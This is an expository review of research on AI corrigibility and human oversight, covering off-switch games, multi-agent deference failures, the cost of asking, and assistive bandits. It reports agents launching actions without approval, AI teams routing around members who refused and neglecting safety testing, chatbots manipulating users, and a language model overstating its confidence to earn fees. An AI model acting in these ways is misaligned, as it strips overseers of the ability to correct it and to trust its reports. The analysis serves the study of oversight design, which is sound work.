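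In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt state what must accompany obedience for it to protect her. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new window after she does. They define three conditions:

- The agent is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down whenever she requests it, including in situations where she would not in fact make the request.
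- The human is *vigilant* if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe and how the agent will really behave, she would be better off without it. She may also request it when there is no need.
- The agent is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave her no worse off, in expectation, than a neutral level of zero. This excludes an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

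An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that the expected value of such an agent to her is never negative. Whenever she has reason to stop it, she asks and it stops. At all other times, letting it continue is at least as good as stopping it. The overall result is therefore at least as good as permanent shutdown, which is worth at least zero because the agent is cautious.

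A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever she ought to. She can do this without knowing anything, but only by requesting shutdown all the time, which makes the agent useless. The more she knows about what the agent will do, the fewer needless requests she has to make. If she is vigilant, the agent cannot avoid shutdown by deceiving her or withholding information, because she would then fail to make a request she ought to make. Other kinds of manipulation remain possible. Carey and Everitt mention an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue, because on balance she is better off.

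They contrast this with *shutdown alignment*, which requires only that the agent shut down whenever it should, whatever she says. A chatbot could manipulate the user, do the opposite of what she asks and still stop at the right times, because it has inferred what she wants. But if she came to want only to be obeyed, that chatbot would be worth −1 to her, and shutting it down would be worth 0. Carey and Everitt call an agent *non-obstructive* if it would remain at least as good for her as shutdown after a change in her values and behaviour. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that leaves her vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance.

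This is another reason for caution about the agent that runs legacy code without asking. Suppose that, unknown to the agent, a failed deletion on version 2.0 now gives her a payoff of −100 instead of −1. If the agent always defers, she refuses on both versions and the payoff is 0. If it keeps running legacy code without asking, the expected payoff is (3 − 100 + 5)/4 = −23. Always deferring lowered the payoff by 0.75 in the original game, but it protects her when the agent is wrong about her values.

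The protection is hard to engineer because both vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility. A designer who knew that utility could build an agent to maximise it and would have little need for instructions. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest methods that might bring the human close to vigilance without the designer knowing her utility, such as training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans or having AI advisers debate a plan's merits for her. They expect some existing methods to be insufficient, since the guarantee requires her to be vigilant with probability one.

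## Several agents under one human

The off-switch theorem assumes that the agent acts alone. Supervising several agents is harder, because one agent's action can change the value of another's. Agrawal and colleagues study whether agents that would each defer when acting alone also defer as a group. The agents do if the values of their actions are additive, but otherwise they may not.

### The multi-agent off-switch game

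In the main version of the game, two agents each have one possible action. Each agent can act immediately, defer or switch itself off, and they choose simultaneously without communicating. The first agent's action is worth u₁ to the human if the second agent is off, and the second agent's action is worth u₂ if the first is off. If both actions go ahead, they are worth f(u₁, u₂). The *composition function* f describes how the actions help or hinder each other. The human and both agents receive the same payoff, but the agents are unsure of u₁ and u₂ and may disagree about them even though each knows what the other believes.

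The human knows both values but is noisily rational. She picks each outcome the agents have left open with probability proportional to exp(v/β), where v is the outcome's value. If both agents defer, she can allow both actions, either one or neither. If the second agent acts without deferring, she can decide only whether the first agent's action goes ahead.

Each agent's best choice now depends on the other's. Agrawal and colleagues therefore look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is *pure* if no player chooses at random. A game can have more than one equilibrium. For example, when two people meet in a corridor, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right.

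An agent is *individually corrigible* if it would defer when all the other agents are off, as in the original game. A group is corrigible if it is a pure equilibrium for all the agents to defer and if, in every pure equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by deferring as by acting at once or switching itself off.

If the human never errs, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives for any f and any beliefs the agents hold. An agent that defers keeps available every outcome it could have brought about itself, and the human picks the best one. Individually corrigible agents can therefore fail as a group only if they expect the human to make mistakes.

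### When the values add up

If one agent tidies the kitchen and another books a hotel, the value of both actions together is probably close to u₁ + u₂. When both agents defer, the probability that the human allows both actions is then

exp((u₁ + u₂)/β) / [(1 + exp(u₁/β)) × (1 + exp(u₂/β))] = π(u₁) × π(u₂).

The human's choice among four outcomes therefore amounts to two separate decisions, each as reliable as if the other agent did not exist. Agrawal and colleagues use this to show that whatever the second agent does adds the same amount to all three of the first agent's options, so the first agent's incentive to defer does not change. For example, an agent with μ = 0.4, σ = 1 and β = 1 expects 0.43 from deferring and 0.40 from acting when it is alone. If another agent acts at once and its action is worth 2 on average, these values become 2.43 and 2.40.

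When values are additive, a group is therefore corrigible exactly when each of its members is. This holds for any number of agents, and their beliefs need not be normally distributed.

### Two advertising campaigns

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the failure with a firm that has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who oversees both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, and β is 1. The table gives the payoff that agent 1 expects, followed by the payoff that agent 2 expects:

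| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 defers | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 defers** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Both agents are individually corrigible. If the other is off, each expects 0.49 from deferring and 0.48 from acting.

Suppose both agents plan to defer. Agent 1 expects 0.39 from deferring but 0.41 from launching its campaign without asking, so it launches. If agent 1 had deferred, agent 2 would have too, because it would expect 0.40 from deferring and 0.39 from acting. But with campaign 1 running, agent 2 expects 0.03 from deferring and 0.10 from acting, so it also launches. Agent 1 still prefers to act, because with campaign 2 running it expects −0.10 from acting and −0.18 from deferring. The only pure equilibrium is therefore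 for both agents to act without approval, although both expect a better result if both defer.

Agent 1 acts because the manager can no longer stop campaign 2. If she stopped campaign 1, the whole budget would go to campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 keeps 40% of the budget out of campaign 2 by launching its own campaign.

### The marginal contribution

The same reasoning gives a general test. When agent 2 acts, agent 1's choice affects only its *marginal contribution*, the difference its action makes to the total:

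z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that agent 1 defers in this situation if and only if it would defer in the single-agent game over an action worth z. In the advertising example, z is 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Its mean is 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, down from the 0.48 that agent 1 expects from its campaign alone. But if agent 1's beliefs about the two campaigns are independent, the variance falls much further, from 1 to 0.32. This lowers the highest mean at which agent 1 still defers, σ²/(2β), from 0.5 to 0.16, so agent 1 does not defer. Agent 2 does not defer either, because its mean is 0.576 and its threshold is 0.36.

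The manager would have to be much more reliable to keep agent 1 deferring when campaign 2 is also running. When agent 1 is alone, it defers as long as β is at most 1.04, and at that limit she wrongly refuses 28% of actions worth 1. With campaign 2 running, the limit falls to 0.42, where she wrongly refuses only 8% of them.

This example depends on the agents' disagreement. If both expected 0.48 from both campaigns, each agent's marginal contribution would average zero, and each would defer even if the other acted. But agents that agree can also both act without asking if their actions are worth more together. Suppose the two actions together are worth a constant c more than the sum of their separate values, so that z is u₁ + c. With σ = 1 and β = 1, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action defers when it is alone. If c is 0.15 and the other agent acts, its expected contribution is 0.4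 + 0.15 = 0.55, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so it acts without asking. If both agents expect 0.4 from each action, both acting is therefore an equilibrium even though they agree.

A negative c, as when two agents partly duplicate each other's work, can have the opposite effect. An agent working alone that expects 0.8 from its action would act without asking. If another agent is already acting and c is −0.5, its expected contribution falls to 0.3, so it defers. If c is −1.5, its expected contribution is −0.7 and it switches itself off, which also counts as a failure of corrigibility.

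Agrawal and colleagues call the additive result "knife-edge" because even a slight departure from additivity can break it. They are right about the theorem, but a slight departure affects only agents that were already close to the threshold. With c = 0.15, an agent that expects 0.2 from its action still defers when the other acts. Their suggestion that designers keep agents' tasks approximately additive therefore seems sound, especially for agents that are very uncertain about the value of their actions.

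### What the game leaves out

The analysis of non-additive values covers only two agents, with fixed beliefs and no communication. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that taking turns might help, since the first agent to move could show that it is willing to wait. In the advertising table, this depends on which agent goes first. If agent 1 defers first and cannot change its mind, agent 2 also defers, and agent 1 expects 0.39. Agent 1 should therefore defer, because if it acts first, agent 2 also acts and agent 1 expects −0.10. If agent 2 defers first, agent 1 acts, and agent 2 expects 0.03. Agent 2 expects 0.10 if it acts first, so both agents end up acting.

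Simply promising to defer would not be enough, because agent 1 does better by acting if it believes agent 2's promise.

The game also has only one human. Agrawal and colleagues expect greater difficulties when several people with different interests each delegate to agents. *Worse Together* (2026) offers some indirect support, though its experiments measured performance, not deference. In four simulated environments, separate agents serving several users often performed worse than a single coordinator, partly because some requests never reached or influenced the agent. The size and direction of the gap varied with the model and the environment.

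### Agents unsure which game they are playing

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study agents that cannot switch themselves off. Each agent can take one of two ordinary actions or let the human choose between them. The human makes the best choice with probability p and the worst one otherwise, regardless of the stakes. The agents are unsure which of two games they are playing. A game counts as corrigible only if its single equilibrium is for both agents to let the human choose. This standard is stricter than that of Agrawal and colleagues, who allow other equilibria in which deferring is just as good.

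One example could describe two industrial robots that are unsure which of two resources each should process. In one game, the first robot should take resource A and the second should take B. In the other game, these assignments are reversed. If both games are equally likely and p exceeds 2/3, the example's payoffs make asking the human the best choice for each robot, whatever the other does. Neither robot's choice affects the other's incentives, because the payoffs in both games are additive.

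When the second game puts the agents in conflict and, like rock-paper-scissors, has no pure equilibrium, an agent can, for some beliefs, become *more* likely to ask as the human becomes less rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues take this as a warning that interactions between agents can have effects a designer would not expect. However, in their model both agents get their highest payoff of 4 when both ask a rational human, although no outcome of the conflict game gives 4 to both. The result may therefore depend partly on how they model the human's help.

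Dable-Heath and colleagues also consider an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. The human sees the attacker's move before she advises the defender. As in the original game, uncertainty about the payoffs is enough to make the defender ask a fully rational human, but the defender never gains by asking one who chooses at random. They also expect learning to erode deference in groups, as it can for a single agent.

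### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

Language-model agents that behave well individually can also fail as a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on twelve business tasks. The teams achieved more of the business goals but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely. When some members of a consulting team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and continued without them. One agent's refusal therefore did not necessarily stop the project. Similarly, stopping one agent may achieve little if another can carry out the same action.

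*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of this gap. In one task, either a single agent or a project manager with eight programmers built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to trade lives against money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But in a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's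 behaviour when working alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete sepsis software, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences statistically account for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but only 16% in the recommender task. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so even the larger figure does not prove that they caused the gap.

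Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. All five models came from Anthropic, so other developers' models may respond differently.

This mechanism differs from the one in the off-switch game. The advertising agents act without approval because they consider the whole outcome and expect the manager to make mistakes, whereas the programmers pay too little attention to anything outside their own part. The experiments included no human the agents could ask, so they do not show whether teams defer less than single agents.

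Putting one agent in charge could help in the advertising example too, but for a different reason. If agent 1 controlled both campaigns, its best choice would be to scrap campaign 2 and ask the manager about campaign 1, which it expects to be worth 0.49. She would regain control over campaign 1, but the agent would have scrapped campaign 2 without asking her.

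## When asking and overseeing cost something

Whenever an agent defers, someone has to stop what she is doing and answer. The off-switch theorem doesn't account for the time this takes her. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) describe a household robot that asks its owner before every tiny action, such as picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, whether it should shut off. The robot would probably never do anything she didn't want, but it would need so much of her attention that it would be practically useless. A robot that shares her payoff will therefore take some actions without asking, even if it isn't sure she would approve.

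If asking a question lowers utility by k, the incentive to defer falls from Δ to Δ − k. Even a small k can make this negative, because Δ was already below 0.01 for an agent whose belief had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent is certain of its action's value, any positive k makes the incentive negative.

An agent with correct beliefs skips only the questions that aren't worth their cost, but an overconfident one also skips some that are.

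Freedman and Gleave consider two other problems before turning to cost. They first let the game last 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 and another worth 1. If the agent proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut off, it does better by sitting out the round and proposing the other action in the next one than by shutting off. They fix this by letting the human answer "wait", which rejects the action without ending the game. If she orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait", the agent can infer that it has no better action to propose.

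Over many rounds, though, an agent can propose long plans, which are hard to judge. The human then makes more mistakes, and the agent has more reason to ignore her. She could reduce her mistakes by approving one small step at a time, but the number of questions would then grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. In their examples, agents that fail the strict test mostly pause or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out an action the human has just rejected. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the agents still learning from the human's answers. Carey's agent with the sign error also learned from the human's answers, but still took the risky action.

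### When a question is worth its cost

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask* (2026) works out the choice for a robot that has just failed at a task, for instance because its grip was weak or the object was heavy. The right repair costs 1 and the wrong one 11. The robot can act on its own diagnosis, which is correct with probability p, or first ask a human, whose answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. After an uninformative answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. Acting has an expected cost of 11 − 10p and asking has an expected cost of k + 3 − 1.5p, so the robot should ask if

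p < (8 − k)/8.5.

If a question costs 1, the robot should ask unless it is at least 82% sure of its diagnosis. If a question costs 3, the threshold falls to 59%, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

One answer may also serve several decisions. Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, gained 0.5 by asking Alice about a hotel worth between −10 and 90 to her, so a question that costs 4 isn't worthwhile for one booking. If she will make ten such trips and her answer holds for all of them, asking gains 5 in total, so Rob should ask.

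But Rob may get the answer without asking, because Alice can complain after the first night. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that takes such corrections into account and asks when the expected improvement in its work exceeds the cost of the question. General-purpose reasoning models were worse at judging whether another question would help, and generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

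In a bandit problem, an agent that pays for information must eventually stop buying it. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies an agent that sees the reward of its chosen option only if it pays a fixed fee. The fees count as part of the agent's regret, so an agent that paid in every round would add to its regret even after it had found the best option.

In *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), the agent also chooses whom to ask, from teachers with different prices and error rates. When the hotel is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to Alice, asking a teacher who is right three times in four raises Rob's expected payoff from 10 to 17.5, and asking one who is always right raises it to 30. Rob should therefore pay up to 7.5 for the less reliable teacher and up to 20 for the perfect one.

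### The Oversight Game

In these examples, the human and the agent share the cost of a question. William Overman and Mohsen Bayati drop this assumption in *The Oversight Game*, where the two may have different rewards. At each step of a long task, a program with a fixed policy proposes an action. The agent either *plays*, letting the action go ahead, or *asks*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. She can override the action or shut the agent down only if it asks and she oversees, so her safety depends on whether the agent asks.

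Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human doesn't lose. One condition is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. This means that a single function Φ, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes policy. Each player's value is then the potential plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy:

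V(agent) = Φ + A(human's policy), V(human) = Φ + H(agent's policy).

The other condition, which they call the *ask-burden* assumption, is that H does not fall when the agent asks less.

In the proof, the human's policy stays the same when the agent switches to playing, so A does too, and the agent's gain equals the rise in Φ. The human's value changes by the rise in Φ plus the change in H, and the ask-burden assumption ensures that H does not fall. Suppose the agent gains 2 by playing, so Φ rises by 2. If the human liked to be consulted and H fell by 3, she would lose 1. Without a potential, we could not infer from the agent's gain whether she gains or loses.

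The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the human and the agent the same reward, but then the result is true by definition. Overman and Bayati also describe a design with different rewards in which the human can only trust the agent or shut it down. Asking doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, but each question reduces the human's by k. If she oversees with probability r and the agent plays instead of asking, the agent gains r times the action's value to it, and she gains r times the action's value to her, plus k. They assume the action and its consequences are worth at least as much to her as to the agent. The conclusion follows directly from that assumption, with or without a potential.

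That assumption excludes the agents people would worry about. Suppose a commission makes a hotel booking worth 15 to Rob, but the booking is worth −10 to Alice, who oversees half the time. If Rob books without asking, he gains 7.5 on average, and she loses 5 minus the cost of the question. The theorem is therefore more useful as a specification for designers, as Overman and Bayati present it, than as a reason to trust an agent that seeks autonomy.

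They also bound the human's loss when the rewards are only approximately the same. If each player's private reward is at most κ per step, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) from a switch that benefits the agent, where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 200. In one of their experiments with these values, the penalty for a safety violation is 50, so the guarantee there is very weak.

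### Two equilibria

Overman and Bayati prove a stronger result when the players share a reward. This reward includes separate penalties for each unsafe action and for each choice to ask or oversee. If any pair of policies is completely safe, there is a safe pair with the least possible oversight, and neither player can reduce its penalties by a change that keeps the pair safe.

This doesn't rule out unsafe equilibria. One of their examples is an agent that controls a smart lock and has to let in everyone invited to a party. It must work out from the user's email who the guests are. If it does so without oversight, it has an 80% chance of a mistake that costs 40, an expected loss of 32. Asking costs 3 and overseeing costs 3. Counting only this step, the shared payoffs are:

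| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | −32 | −35 |
| **Agent asks** | −35 | −6 |

The agent asking and the human overseeing is an equilibrium. The agent playing and the human trusting is also an equilibrium, because neither asking nor overseeing helps without the other. The agent should ask only if it thinks the human oversees with probability above 3/32, or about 9%. Likewise, the human should oversee only if she thinks the agent asks with probability above 3/32.

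The theory of potential games guarantees that players who each improve their own policy step by step will approach an equilibrium, but depending on where they start, it may not be the better one.

Overman and Bayati tested the game in two settings. In a small grid world, an agent had learned an efficient route before the researchers put lava in three places along it. The human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so she overrode the agent with a random safe move. After about 2,500 rounds of training, violations had fallen from roughly 15% to zero. The agent asked at 28% of steps and the human oversaw at 28%, both down from about half. When the agent was penalised 0.05 for each question and the human 0.5 each time she oversaw, the agent asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, still without violations.

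The second test used 144 office and household tasks, including the smart lock. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the human, and each learned separately from the shared reward. On tasks held out from training, the agent asked in 99% of risky situations and 4% of safe ones, and the copy playing the human oversaw at nearly the same rates. For the whole smart-lock task, Overman and Bayati calculate an expected reward of about 21 for asking only at the risky steps, −32 for never asking and −18 for always asking.

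The models already asked and oversaw in about 85% of risky situations when training began, far above the 9% at which each has reason to do its part. The test therefore shows that they can learn to skip needless questions, but it gives little evidence about players who start out inattentive. No real person took part, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with people to future work.

### A hazard that only the robot can see

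In both tests, the human could recognise a dangerous situation herself. In Tong's game, asking has a cost and, as in the partially observable off-switch game, the agent has information that the human lacks. It knows whether its proposal is hazardous, and she doesn't. Her values are known only to her. The game is a *contextual bandit*, meaning that each round presents a situation and a choice, and the choice doesn't affect later situations. Shutdown lasts only one round.

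Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors can detect whether a shelf bracket is about to give way. The operator on the floor cannot see this, but she knows how much each result would matter to her:

| Result | Value to her | Probability if the bracket is failing | Probability if the rack is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| stack topples | −1,000 | 0.70 | 0 |
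| item falls | −700 | 0.20 | 0 |
| normal pick, rack unstable later | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| faster pick, slight misalignment | 200 | 0 | 0.15 |
| faster pick, no incident | 500 | 0 | 0.80 |

The retrieval is worth −840 on average if the bracket is failing and +430 if the rack is sound. The bracket is failing with probability 0.30. Asking a question subtracts 100 from the payoff, and overseeing subtracts nothing. The robot isn't sure whether the operator would object to the hazard. It assigns probability 0.5 to her having the values in the table and 0.5 to her wanting the retrieval even with a failing bracket.

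Consider first a robot that has detected the hazard and expects an operator who objects to stop it. Let b be the probability that she objects. Asking costs 100 and prevents an expected loss of 840b, so it is worthwhile if

b > 100/840 ≈ 0.12.

The probability of a hazard does not appear here because the robot already knows there is one. When b is 0.5, the robot should ask.

Now consider an operator who reads nothing into the question. She relies on her prior probability q that the bracket is failing, so she expects 430(1 − q) − 840q from the retrieval. She oversees only if this is negative, which requires

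q > 430/1,270 ≈ 0.34.

At q = 0.30 she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she trusts the robot even if it asks. The robot can predict this, and asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so it doesn't ask and the stack probably topples. This happens even though the human and robot want the same thing, the robot knows of the danger, and she would have stopped the retrieval if she had known too.

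This happens whenever b is above 0.12 and q is at most 0.34, a region that Tong calls a "slab" of avoidable harm. Oddly, an operator who objects to the hazard would be better off if failing brackets were more common, because the added danger would lead her to oversee when asked. With q = 0.40, the robot would ask whenever it detected a hazard, and she would expect 0.6 × 430 − 0.4 × 100 = 218, compared with 49 in the safer warehouse.

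### What makes a question credible

She doesn't need a more dangerous warehouse if both know that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The question is then a *credible ask*. It raises her probability of a hazard to 1, and she stops the retrieval whatever her prior was. Compared with never asking, the expected gain is

0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

Tong therefore attributes the 0.34 threshold to questions that carry no information, not to the warehouse itself. The same would apply to a coding agent that has found a hidden fault in a change its non-technical boss wants.

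The robot must also stay silent when the rack is sound. Suppose it asks in a share s of those cases. If s is below 0.84, the question still raises the operator's probability of a hazard above 0.34, so she stops the retrieval if she objects to the hazard. But each false alarm reduces the payoff by 100 for the question and by an average of 0.5 × 430 = 215 for the good retrievals she stops. The expected gain falls to 96 − 220.5s, which is negative when s exceeds about 0.44. When s is between about 0.44 and 0.84, she would therefore still obey the alarm even though the expected gain is negative.

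People may also stop reading the agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. It also reports that paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests.

The robot's requests are also credible only because it shares the human's payoff. A robot that earned a fee for each retrieval and bore none of the damage would never warn anyone. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies such an agent. Before each task, the agent reports high or low confidence to a user who doesn't know how honest or able it is. It earns a fee if she gives it the task, whether or not it succeeds.

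They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would see a failure after a confident report as an honest mistake. An agent that expected to fail could then claim high confidence and collect the fee without damaging its reputation for honesty.

Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's position and told the model its true probability of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. They calculate that such reporting destroys 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of this loss remains even if the user understands the agent's strategy, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. Whether the agent's questions are credible therefore depends partly on how it earns its reward, which a better interface cannot change.

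### Learning from accidents, or asking early

An operator who infers nothing from questions can still learn from results over repeated rounds. Tong assumes that the hazard persists and the robot keeps playing, and bounds the expected number of rounds before the operator is worried enough to oversee. Let L be the distance her belief has to move, measured in log odds (the logarithm of the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of none), and let η be the average distance that one result moves it when the hazard is real. The expected number of rounds is at least L/η. It may be higher because the last result can carry her belief past the threshold, but the excess is at most the largest possible single step divided by η.

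The bound doesn't apply to the warehouse, because a sound rack never topples, so a single accident proves the hazard. One retrieval with a failing bracket is always enough. Even the mildest result in the table, a normal pick with later instability, is twice as likely with a failing bracket as without one, and raises her probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 0.46. Learning this way costs 840 on average.

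An operator takes much longer to learn about a fault when its effects are less clear. Suppose a retrieval damages goods 20% of the time if the bracket is failing and 10% of the time if it is sound. Damage costs 11,000 and a clean retrieval is worth 1,700, so a retrieval still averages −840 with a failing bracket and +430 with a sound one. If the operator starts with a 5% probability of a hazard, L is about 2.27 and η is about 0.044. She needs between 51 and 67 rounds on average, and her expected loss is more than 40,000.

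The robot can speed this up by asking even though she will trust it this time. In Tong's repeated model, she decides whether to oversee before she takes the question into account, so the question affects only later rounds. If the robot asks only when there is a hazard, she is certain of the hazard from the next round on. Tong compares a robot that asks in every round with one that never asks. Asking costs 100 per round from the start and prevents an expected loss of 840b per round from the second round on. With a discount factor γ, it is worthwhile if

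b > 100/(840γ).

For γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.13 instead of 0.12 because the robot incurs the cost of the first question one round before the operator acts on it.

Whether asking early is better than waiting for results depends on how informative the results are. In the warehouse, asking early wastes 100, because the operator will learn enough from the first retrieval anyway. With the less obvious fault, one early question can prevent more than fifty harmful rounds.

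A robot that asks forever also ignores what it learns about her. If she lets the retrieval go ahead in the second round, even though she now knows of the hazard, she evidently doesn't object and the robot can stop asking. With γ = 0.9, the two questions then cost 190 in present value. If she does object, asking gains 6,560 over never asking. Asking is therefore worthwhile if b exceeds 190/6,750, or about 0.03, compared with 0.13 for a robot that never stops asking.

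Even this only improves on a fixed rule. Nobody has worked out the best policy for the repeated game, in which the robot decides each round whether to ask a question or let the operator learn from results. Tong also doesn't know whether that policy would have a simple threshold.

The existing thresholds assume that the operator's values are independent of the hazard, but the two may be related. If operators who handle fragile goods tend to work in older buildings with weaker racks, an operator's values are evidence about the bracket, and the robot can learn about both from her decision to oversee. Tong leaves this case open, as well as the case in which actions have lasting physical effects. A toppled stack blocks the aisle for the next retrieval, so when deciding whether to ask, the robot would have to consider everything that an accident would prevent it from doing later.

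## Helping a human who is still learning what she wants

The warehouse operator didn't know that a bracket was failing, but she knew how much a toppled stack would matter to her. People often don't know how much an outcome will matter to them. Someone who has never tried a hotel, a diet or a new way of arranging her desk finds out how much she likes it by trying it, and her early choices may be mistakes by her own later standards.

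### The assistive bandit

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that helps a human who is still learning what she wants. There are several arms, each with a fixed average reward that neither the human nor the agent knows at the start. In each round, the human suggests an arm, the agent decides which arm to pull, and the human sees the reward. The agent sees her suggestions but never the rewards. It tries to minimise regret, measured against always pulling the best arm.

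Here the agent can override the human, whereas in the off-switch game the human could override the agent. Milli and colleagues also studied an agent that could disobey orders, but their human knew her own reward. The agent can do at least as well as the human would alone by always pulling the arm she suggests. It should override her only when it can expect to do better than it would by following her suggestions.

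### Copying her most frequent choice

Consider first a human who already knows what she wants. She suggests the best arm more often than any other, but makes random mistakes at a constant rate. An agent that always pulls her most frequent suggestion so far then has a finite expected regret, however long the task lasts. The probability that a worse arm still leads the count falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the expected number of wrong pulls adds up to a finite total. If she suggests arm i with probability fᵢ and its average reward is μᵢ, and an asterisk marks the best arm, the expected regret is at most

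Σ (μ* − μᵢ)/(√f* − √fᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the other arms. Suppose Alice picks the better of two hotels 70% of the time, and it is better by 0.2 per stay. Alone, she loses 0.06 per trip on average, forever. If Rob books her most frequent choice, the expected loss never exceeds 2.4 in total, which is what she would lose alone in 40 trips.

A human who is still learning what she wants is harder to help than one who already knows. Even for a bandit algorithm that observes every reward, regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds, and the agent has no more information than that algorithm. Chan and colleagues therefore start with a weaker goal, *consistency*, which means that average regret per round approaches zero.

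The agent can achieve consistency if the human most often suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far. It pulls each arm on a schedule that becomes sparser but never ends, and in all other rounds it pulls her most frequent suggestion. The scheduled pulls eventually give her accurate averages, so she comes to suggest the best arm most often. These pulls also take up a shrinking share of the rounds. For example, an agent that explores only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on spends 1% of the first 10,000 rounds exploring.

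Without these scheduled pulls, the agent can settle permanently on a worse option. Suppose Alice's usual hotel is always worth 0.5 to her. A new one is worth 1 after a good stay and 0 after a bad one, and 70% of stays are good. Alice is a *greedy* learner, who always suggests the hotel with the best average so far, and she tries the new one first. With probability 0.3, that stay is bad and she suggests her usual hotel next. Rob books her most frequent suggestion, or her latest one if there is a tie, so he books the usual hotel. That stay teaches her nothing new, so she keeps suggesting the usual hotel and Rob keeps booking it. She never returns to the new hotel, which would have been worth 0.2 more per trip on average.

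Chan and colleagues prove that copying a greedy learner can fail in this way. A learner's mistake can lead her to keep making it, whereas random mistakes cancel out over time. An agent that treats her as merely noisy will count each repeat of the mistake as new evidence of what she likes.

### A poor strategy that reveals every reward

Suppose there are two arms, A and B, and each pull pays either 0 or 1. The human follows a rule called *win-stay-lose-shift*. She suggests the arm just pulled if it paid 1, and the other arm if it paid 0.

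This is a poor strategy for someone acting alone. If A pays a reward of 1 in 80% of rounds and B does so in 40%, she leaves A after 20% of pulls and B after 60%, so in the long run she pulls B a quarter of the time. Her average reward is 0.7, compared with 0.8 if she always pulled A, and it doesn't improve with experience.

But the agent can infer the exact reward of the last pull from each suggestion. If the agent pulled A, the reward was 1 if she now suggests A and 0 if she suggests B. The agent can therefore reconstruct every past reward and run the best available bandit algorithm as if it had seen the rewards itself, so the pair can match the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit.

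Suppose arm A has given rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, nobody has tried arm B, and the human now suggests B. If the agent initially considered all success rates equally likely, it now expects a reward of 0.67 from A and 0.5 from B. Her suggestion gives the agent useful information about A, but if this is the last round, the agent should override her and pull A.

A person who is better at learning alone is therefore not always easier to help. What matters to the agent is how much her choices reveal, and Chan and colleagues give a lower bound on how much they must reveal. Suppose each of N arms is equally likely to be the best, and the agent pulls a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f(t). Her suggestions up to that round must then carry at least

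(1 − f(t)) log₂N − 1

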